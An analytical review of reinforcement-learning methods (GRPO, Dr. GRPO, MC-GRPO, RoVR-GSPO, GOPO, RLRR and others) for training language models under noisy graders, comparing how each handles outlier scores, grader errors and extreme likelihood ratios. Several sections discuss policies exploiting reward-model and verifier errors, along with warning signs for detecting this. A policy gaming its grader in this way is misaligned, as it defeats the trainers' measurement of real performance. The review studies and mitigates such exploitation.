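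Wang's study includes 74 training runs, not all of which collapsed, and many delivered the prediction signal in another way. Eleven runs kept this form of bonus throughout, with the usual division by the standard deviation and no safeguard, and all eleven collapsed. A 4B policy trained with the bonus but without that division finished at 52.9 per cent. A similar run with no bonus finished at 57.9 per cent, so the bonus didn't help even when it didn't cause a collapse. Dropping the groups in which every attempt had failed also prevented collapse, with a final score of 40.7 per cent. Removing the division after a collapse did not reverse it.

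Of the experiments described here, Wang's control best separates amplified noise from exploitation. It replaced the bonus with random numbers that varied just as much from step to step but that the agent could not influence. Success late in training averaged 23.4 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for the baseline, but the run never collapsed. Amplified noise was enough to roughly halve the agent's success rate, but the fall to zero required a reward that the agent could learn to control. This comparison rests on one run of each kind. Two other controllable bonuses did not cause a collapse, so control and amplification together do not always reduce success to zero.

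### Extreme likelihood ratios

A third cause of instability can arise even when the rewards contain no errors. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the likelihood ratio between the current policy and the one that sampled the answer. This ratio has no upper limit, whereas an advantage in a group of eight cannot exceed 2.65 in magnitude.

If a verifier correctly accepts one answer in a group of eight, each of the seven wrong answers gets an advantage of −0.38. If the ratio for one token in a wrong answer then reaches 20, clipping does not reduce that token's weight in the gradient, which is −7.6, nearly three times in magnitude the largest advantage an outlying score could produce.

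*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* attributes unstable GRPO updates to extreme likelihood ratios of this kind. It replaces the arithmetic mean over an answer's tokens with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a single large value, and reports gains over GRPO of up to 4.1 points on mathematics tests with a seven-billion-parameter model. The "token reward outliers" that it suppresses are rewards already multiplied by likelihood ratios. The term is easy to confuse with noisy scores, but a token can be an outlier even when the grader's score is exactly right. Zheng and colleagues make a related argument for GSPO.

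If sampling and training calculate probabilities identically, a run that takes one gradient step per batch has no extreme probability ratios. Outlier scores or exploitable grader errors can still harm it.

Extreme ratios can also be a symptom of another problem. When a policy rapidly adopts an exploit, the change in its token probabilities pushes the ratios away from 1. Extreme ratios that appear after a run has begun to fail are therefore weak evidence that they caused the failure.

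### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can distinguish these three mechanisms using training logs that record each answer's score and advantage, the likelihood ratios, and grades from a second, more trusted grader on a sample of answers. A final accuracy score is not enough to tell the mechanisms apart.

| Cause | Scores and regrading | Likelihood ratios | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
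| Outliers distorting group statistics | A few scores far from their group; regrading finds errors with no shared feature | Ordinary before the decline | Correct or cap the outlying scores |
| An exploitable error | Training score rises above the trusted grade; wrongly accepted answers grow alike | Ordinary at first, possibly larger as the exploit spreads | Replace the grader |
| Extreme ratios | Regrading confirms the scores | Extreme values before the decline | Take one gradient step per batch |

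The order of events matters as much as the size of any one value, because all three patterns may appear together in logs that begin after accuracy has fallen.

By these tests, the evidence for exploitation is strongest in Li, Wu and Liu's experiment, which changed only the judge and repeated each condition ten times. It is also strong in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where a second grader revealed the growing gap and runs with other verifiers stayed stable. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the disagreement between two process reward models also suggests exploitation. Extreme ratios could have contributed to that failure, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the run with a verifier remained stable under the same algorithm.

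None of these runs clearly shows a few extreme scores from a noisy reward model badly distorting the group statistics. The first three used graders with bounded scores. Wang's agents come closest, because normalisation enlarged their advantages, but the cause was a small bonus in groups whose scores were otherwise nearly tied.

Outliers and exploitation may still interact. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that exploitation often begins with advantages of the wrong sign, which make bad answers more likely. They measure how easily a small change in the reward model could flip each sign. For a reward model whose last layer is linear, with advantages that subtract only the group mean, the measure is

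$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where A_j is the answer's advantage, h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and h̄ is the group's average representation. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 and a distance of 2 from the average has a value of 0.05, so a small change to the last layer could reverse its update. With an advantage of 0.4 and a distance of 1, the value is 0.4 and the sign is much more secure.

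Ono and colleagues gave less weight to answers with low values of their measure, which reduced exploitation in summarisation and instruction-following. The result supports their assumption but does not prove it, and they did not test reasoning. Logging the measure in a reasoning run with a reward model would add little overhead and could show whether unreliable signs become common before the true score falls.

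Miao and colleagues base another warning sign on their finding about distances between representations. They measure the share of new answers whose representations lie improbably far from those of the original policy's answers. With a threshold of 1 per cent, this test should flag about one in 100 ordinary answers if the representations follow a normal distribution, and a rising share suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model. They developed the method for PPO with human preferences, and it relies on their own reward model design.

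Wang combined three signs into a rule for predicting collapse in his agents: less varied output, prediction accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and episodes that used at least 95 per cent of the allowed steps. The rule flagged three collapses that had not been used to set it, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

Such signs can show that a run is failing without identifying the cause. Wang also trained Qwen3-8B with the prediction task as a separate loss, so the predictions never entered the reward or its normalisation. Two of three runs still fell to zero successes, and their output became short and repetitive. The third reached 85.0 per cent success, the best result of any run that trained on the true observations.

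## Experiments that change how advantages are computed

Researchers can change the advantage formula while keeping the policy, grader and training problems the same, so these experiments directly test whether outliers do damage by distorting the group's mean and standard deviation. If they do, a formula that limits the influence of outliers should produce a better policy, with the largest gain where scores are noisiest. An improvement alone is weaker evidence, because most of the new formulas also change the size of the updates or the relative weight of different prompts.

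### Replacing the mean

MC-GRPO, the method that Kim proposes, replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{median}}{\text{MAD}+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The method samples G + 1 answers, an odd number, so that the scores have a single middle value. It then leaves the median answer out of the update because its advantage is zero.

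Kim argues that training with small groups works badly because a noisy mean gives some advantages the wrong sign. To measure the harm, Kim reversed the signs of a random share of advantages in a GRPO run on GSM8K with groups of eight. Reversing 5 per cent of the advantages lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with GRPO and then with MC-GRPO, for three group sizes.

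| Policy | Test | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

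The average gain falls from 3.5 points with two answers to 2.4 with four and 0.9 with eight. This fits the hypothesis, since a single score moves the mean more in a smaller group. The extra answer does not explain the gain. When Kim gave GRPO the same extra answer for Qwen3-1.7B and dropped the answer with the smallest advantage, accuracy was 79.7, 80.4 and 83.3 per cent with two, four and eight answers, below MC-GRPO each time.

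However, the scores in these experiments leave little room for outliers. On GSM8K, an exact match earned 2 points, a numerically equal answer in another form earned 1.5, and a wrong answer earned 0. On MATH-500, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. With only two possible scores, subtracting the mean never gives an advantage the wrong sign, so using the median instead has no sign errors to correct.

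With two-valued scores the MAD is also always zero, because more than half of an odd-sized group shares the median score. Taken literally, the formula then gives the majority an advantage of zero and the minority an advantage equal to the score difference divided by ε, which is enormous. The policy learns only from the right answers to hard problems and the wrong answers to easy ones. Advantages that large would also make Kim's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, negligible. These big changes to GRPO are unrelated to outliers and could account for much of the gain on MATH-500.

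The adaptive robust estimator in the multi-agent paper by Li and colleagues changes only the centre. It splits the scores into blocks and finds a robust centre for each, by minimising a loss that grows more slowly than the square for distant scores. The median of these block centres, μ̃, then replaces the mean:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\tilde\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

The estimator still divides by the ordinary standard deviation σ, so it only shifts every advantage by the same amount. The difference in advantage between two correctly scored answers is the same as in GRPO.

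Adding the same constant to every advantage has little effect on the average update, because the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities average to zero under the policy that sampled them. It mainly changes the update's noise. The estimator's small gains on MATH500 in the Cauchy-noise experiment are about what one would expect from this.

The dual-channel paper, also by Li and colleagues, tested a robust centre with an ordinary scale offline. At the largest shift, this combination retained 0.035 of the clean contrast, no better than GRPO's 0.036.

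Splitting a group into blocks also has limited value at GRPO's usual group sizes. The method needs at least nine scores to tolerate one fully corrupted block and one bad score in each remaining block. In simulations with 128 scores, 16 of them raised by 8, the block estimator used in the dual-channel paper had a typical error of 0.117 when all the bad scores fell in one block, compared with 0.272 for a robust centre without blocks. When the bad scores were spread across blocks, the errors were almost equal, at 0.270 and 0.272. GRPO samples the answers in a group independently, so there is no obvious reason for bad scores to fall in one block.

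### Limiting each score's distance from the centre

The dual-channel method, RoVR-GSPO, limits how far any score can lie from the centre before it computes the scale. For a score at distance u from a robust centre θ, it uses

$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},\qquad A_i=\frac{\chi_\kappa(r_i-\theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2+\frac1G\sum_j\chi_\kappa(r_j-\theta)^2}}$$

Small distances hardly change, and large ones approach the cap κ. The constant s_min, set to 0.001, prevents division by zero. With κ = 1 and the median as the centre, the mistaken score of 10.1 in the earlier group of eight has a distance of 0.99 instead of 9.45. The advantages of the best and worst of the other seven answers then differ by 1.55, compared with 0.22 in GRPO. The cap therefore preserves most of the training signal from those seven answers, but the misgraded answer still has the largest advantage, +2.37,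 so the update still reinforces it.

In the offline test with the largest shift, this formula retained 0.520 of the clean contrast. That figure depends heavily on the cap, κ. A cap of 1 is about six times the typical within-group standard deviation of 0.165, so one capped score still almost doubles the scale. A rough calculation suggests that with half the cap, the formula would retain about 0.8 of the contrast. The best cap also depends on the reward model's units, whereas GRPO's advantages don't depend on them. If a grader's scores were ten times as large, a cap of 1 would flatten most of the differences between ordinary answers.

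RoVR-GSPO also changes the likelihood ratio, replacing GSPO's plain average of an answer's token log-ratios with a smooth robust average over contiguous blocks of text. When Li and colleagues disturbed one token's log-ratio by 16 standard deviations in saved answers, the answer's log-weight moved 26 per cent less than with GSPO. When they disturbed a fifth of the tokens, it moved 87 per cent less.

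They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each change alone and with both together, using InternLM2-1.8B-Reward as the grader. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs.

| Training method | MATH500 | Gaokao | Minerva | AIME25 | AMC23 | Average gain over GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 74.5 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 8.9 | 56.7 | – |
| Reward side only | 74.7 | 40.6 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
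| Ratio side only | 74.5 | 40.9 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 59.2 | 2.20 |
| Both | 75.8 | 42.1 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 64.2 | 3.97 |

The reward-side change produced less than half as much gain as the ratio-side change, which leaves the scores alone. This suggests that outlying rewards were not the main source of trouble. Two thirds of the reward-side gain comes from AIME25, where one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The two separate gains add up to 3.20, and combining the changes adds a further 0.77, which is about one standard error.

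If the hypothesis is right, using both changes should help more with the reward model, whose scores have no fixed limits, than with a rule-based verifier. The results seem to support this. Using both changes raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 3.97 points with the reward model and 2.08 with the verifier. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the gains were 1.96 and 1.27.

This pattern depends on AIME25 and AMC23, which together have only 70 problems. On the three larger tests, Qwen's average gain was 2.8 points with the verifier and 1.9 with the reward model, the reverse of the prediction. OLMo's average gain was 0.7 points with the verifier and 0.8 with the reward model. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the method helps more when the grader is noisier.

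### Removing or replacing the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which removes the limit on an outlier's advantage. If outliers were the main problem, this change should make training worse or at least no better.

Li and colleagues tested this while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from the rest of the group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They tested each reward design with and without the division. The table gives percentage win rates against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4o.

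| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with division | Without | Arena-Hard creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Leaving out the division gave better results in five of the six comparisons. The team reports that it had little effect in mathematics, where an exact checker gave scores of 0 or 1. Both findings fit the team's explanation that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise in nearly tied scores. They are hard to reconcile with outliers being the main problem in this setting, because leaving out the division gives outliers more weight. However, the team did not measure the noise in the reward model's scores, and the two Arena-Hard results that differ by 7 points have slightly overlapping confidence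 intervals.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, kept the division by a measure of spread but replaced the standard deviation with two measures that extreme scores barely affect. These were the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.4826, and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) divided by 1.349. The constants make both measures equal the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with groups of eight responses and scores between 0 and 1, and averaged each result over three seeds.

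| Measure of spread | GSM8K | MATH | Steps at the clipping limits | Variance of gradient size (standard deviation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 67.3% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 1.00 |
| Scaled MAD | 67.5% | 40.7% | 9.9% | 0.88 |
| Scaled interquartile range | 67.4% | 40.6% | 10.6% | 0.92 |

The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between seeds, which is about 0.3 points. The robust measures made updates steadier, but the cause is uncertain because AGPO's measure of spread also helps set the clipping limit and the sampling temperature. Replacing it therefore changed three parts of the algorithm at once.

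The MAD is also a poor divisor for exact-match grades. In a group of eight answers scored 0 or 1, it is zero for every mixed group except an even split. AGPO adds only 10⁻⁸ to the divisor, so a lone correct answer would get an advantage of almost 90 million. Accuracy could hardly have stayed within 0.2 points of the standard version if such groups had entered the update unchanged, so the code probably handled them in a way the formula doesn't show.

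### Using ranks instead of scores

A formula that uses only the order of the scores removes the effect of an outlier's size completely. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best answer in a group +2, the worst −2, and space the others evenly between them:

$$A_i=2-\frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i-1)}{G-1}$$

They argue that a reward model trained on pairs of answers is more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is. The table shows the results of applying this formula and the earlier ones to the group of eight with the misgraded worst answer.

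| Formula | Misgraded answer | Best answer | Gap between best and worst of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.64 | −0.27 | 0.22 |
| Robust centre, ordinary standard deviation | +2.99 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Median and MAD | +37.8 | +1.00 | 2.80 |
| Capped distance, κ = 1 | +2.37 | +0.58 | 1.55 |
| Ranks | +2.00 | +1.43 | 3.43 |

With ranks, the gap is the same as it would be without the error. If outliers were the main problem, ranking should therefore be one of the most effective remedies.

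Choi and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on summarisation, chat and instruction-following, sampling eight answers per prompt. At each checkpoint, GPT-5 compared an answer from the rank-trained policy with one from the GRPO policy. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, the rank-trained policy won 57 per cent of comparisons in summarisation and 53 per cent in chat. It also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

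Part of this advantage may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, but with these ranks it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. Typical advantages are therefore about 31 per cent larger, and Choi and colleagues report that the policy moved away from its starting point faster. AdamW would cancel a uniform increase if there were no KL penalty, but with a penalty the larger advantages weaken its relative effect. Comparing the policies at equal distance from the starting model would separate faster learning from larger steps.

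One version of RLRR, the method in *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. This version converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, and then applies GRPO's usual normalisation. The advantages have the same pattern as in GOPO but the same average size as in GRPO.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on writing tasks with two existing reward models, once with raw scores and once with ranks derived from the same scores. Ranks raised the result on WritingBench, a 100-point writing benchmark, from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. This is the cleanest comparison between scores and ranks, and the gain is small. Switching to a new reward model, which reads several answers together and ranks them directly, made a much larger difference, bringing the result to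 81.33.

For mathematics, Niu and colleagues add a rank-based bonus to the verifier's grade s_i:

$$s_i+0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i}-1\right)$$

where r_i is the answer's rank and r_max is the lowest rank in the group. They rank all right answers above all wrong ones, and rank shorter right answers higher. This version reached an average of 55.4 per cent on eight mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, compared with 53.4 for GRPO, and 65.9 against 62.9 with an eight-billion-parameter one. These gains do not isolate the effect of ranks, because RLRR also draws on a second grader, considers length, and learns from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

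In those uniform groups, the bonus supplies all the variation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1 and the bonus is no longer small. The same happened with the prediction bonus given to Wang's agents. Niu and colleagues guard against an inflated bonus by capping the advantage of wrong answers at +0.001 and keeping that of right answers at or above −0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training can then discourage the lowest-ranked ones but barely encourages any.

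*Pref-GRPO* applies a similar idea to image generation. A model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the comparisons are consistent, these win rates are the same evenly spaced rewards that RLRR uses. The paper reports steadier training and less exploitation of the reward model. However, it also switched from a model that scores single images to one that compares pairs, so the improvement could come from the new grader rather than from the use of win rates. A group of eight images also needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

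Ranking gives full weight to a group whose scores are nearly tied. The four scores from the earlier example differ by only a few thousandths, but they get advantages of −0.67, +2, −2 and +0.67. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gives such a group almost no weight. Both changes improved on GRPO in chat tasks with reward models, although they treat outliers and near-ties in opposite ways. The reward models may have had different faults, or some of the gains may have come from side effects such as larger updates.

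Ranking also discards the size of real differences between rewards. In the earlier example of probability forecasts, one answer is overconfident and seven are accurate. The overconfident answer ranks highest in 80% of cases and lowest in the rest, so its average advantage is +1.2 and the policy learns to be overconfident, as it does with GRPO.

### Weights and corrections based on error rates

S-GRPO, by Shen and colleagues, keeps GRPO's advantages but multiplies them by a weight for each group. The weight is based on an assumed rate of flipped grades and is smaller for groups in which most answers received the same grade. They report gains of 2.2 to 2.5 points over Dr. GRPO on mathematics when no grades were deliberately flipped. With 20 per cent of grades flipped, the model kept learning under S-GRPO but not under standard GRPO.

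A calculation shows why lopsided groups should get less weight. Suppose each grade in a group of eight has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, and right and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand. The multiplier that minimises the mean squared error between the noisy and true advantages is 0.82 for an even split and 0.70 for a lone accepted answer. If the policy solves the question only 1 per cent of the time, the multiplier for a lone accepted answer falls to about 0.08, because the acceptance is probably a mistake. The right weight therefore depends on the question's difficulty as well as the grader's error rate.

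Another approach corrects the grades themselves. If the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and J are known, the corrected grade is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}$$

where r̃ is the grade that the verifier gave. Its average is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14.

This correction has no effect on GRPO's usual advantages, because they do not change when every score in a group is shifted or scaled by the same amount. In Dr. GRPO it multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the average size of the update but also magnifies its noise. To restore the average update in GRPO, a correction must also replace the measured standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if the grades were correct.

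El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates and use them to correct the grades. They report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming with reward models as graders. If the rates are the same for every answer, this correction can only change the size of updates and the balance between prompts or between reward and KL penalty. It cannot identify which answers the grader misjudged. Estimating separate rates for different answer formats could help more, since Xin found that checkers fail much more often on some formats than others.

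### When the outlier is the only right answer

The main objection to all these remedies is that reducing the influence of unusual scores might suppress the most useful answer in the group. On a hard problem, the one right answer looks like an outlier. The table shows the advantages when a 0/1 verifier accepts one of nine answers.

| Formula | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
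| GRPO | +2.83 | −0.35 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.89 | −0.11 |
| Adaptive robust estimator, three blocks | +3.18 | 0 |
| MC-GRPO (median and MAD) | 1/ε | 0 |
| AGPO with MAD | 0.89/ε | −0.11/ε |
| RoVR-GSPO, three blocks | +3.00 | 0 |
| GOPO ranks, tied answers share the average | +2.00 | −0.25 |
| GOPO ranks, ties broken at random | +2.00 | From +1.50 to −2.00 |
| RLRR with verifier and rank bonus | +2.81 | From −0.21 to −0.52 |

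None of these formulas suppresses the rare success. MC-GRPO and the MAD version of AGPO give it too much weight, because the median and the MAD are both zero here and the accepted answer's distance from the centre is divided by only ε. A minimum divisor, such as the one in RoVR-GSPO, would prevent this only if it were large enough.

RoVR-GSPO's cap does little here because the formula divides by the scale of the capped distances. With a single block and the published settings, it gives the same advantages as GRPO for any group of 0/1 grades, apart from the effect of s_min. The robust centre makes the capped distances add up to zero, and when scores take only two values, that constraint and the normalisation determine every advantage. With three blocks, two contain only zeros, so the centre is zero and the rejected answers have no effect on the update.

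Capping also does little harm when a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer. If the score of 10.1 in the group of eight had been deserved, capping it would have lowered that answer's advantage from +2.64 to +2.37.

Ranking answers requires a rule for ties. Suppose a group has one correct answer and eight wrong ones. If tied answers share the average of their positions, the wrong answers all get the same small penalty. If the software breaks ties at random, three of the eight get a positive advantage, and a group of nine wrong answers produces a full-sized update based only on their random order. Choi and colleagues used reward models with real-valued scores, which rarely tie, so their results do not show how the method would work with a verifier. RLRR breaks ties with its second grader, so its ordering of wrong answers depends on that grader's accuracy.

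More seriously, none of these formulas can distinguish a rare success from a false positive, because the nine grades are the same in both cases. S-GRPO's weights therefore reduce the benefit of a real success by the same factor as the harm from a false positive. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the group, such as a grade from another grader or a check of the answer's reasoning.

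### Limits of the comparisons

Few of these experiments measure how much results vary between training runs. The dual-channel mathematics results and AGPO's results come from three runs each. The tables in Kim and in Niu and colleagues give one figure per setting, without a spread. Choi and colleagues sampled answers with several seeds, but this does not measure variation between training runs. Many of the gains are between half a point and three points, small enough that a few more runs could change the conclusion.

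Most of the evidence also comes from Qwen models. Choi and colleagues used only Qwen, and Kim used it in four of five settings. Qwen was also the policy model in the comparison of reward-side and ratio-side changes, AGPO's test of spread measures, and the writing comparison between scores and ranks. The DARLING ablation used Llama, but on chat and writing tasks. In the experiments with flipped grades, reward noise affected model families differently, so a remedy that helps Qwen may not help other families equally.

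The experiments also did not test their methods under the same noise. Only the multi-agent experiment trained a policy on scores with added outliers, and its estimator keeps the ordinary standard deviation, so it could not preserve the differences among the clean scores. The experiments with capped distances and ranks used each grader's unaltered scores, and none reports how often a group contained an outlier during training. A formula may therefore have improved results even if there were no outliers.

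A better test would train the same starting policy separately with GRPO, capped distances and ranks, using the same reward model and keeping the average squared advantage equal. Experimenters would add spikes to the scores of randomly chosen answers at several rates, including zero, and repeat each run with several seeds. If outliers harm training by distorting the group statistics, the three formulas should perform about equally without spikes, and GRPO should fall further behind as spikes become more common.
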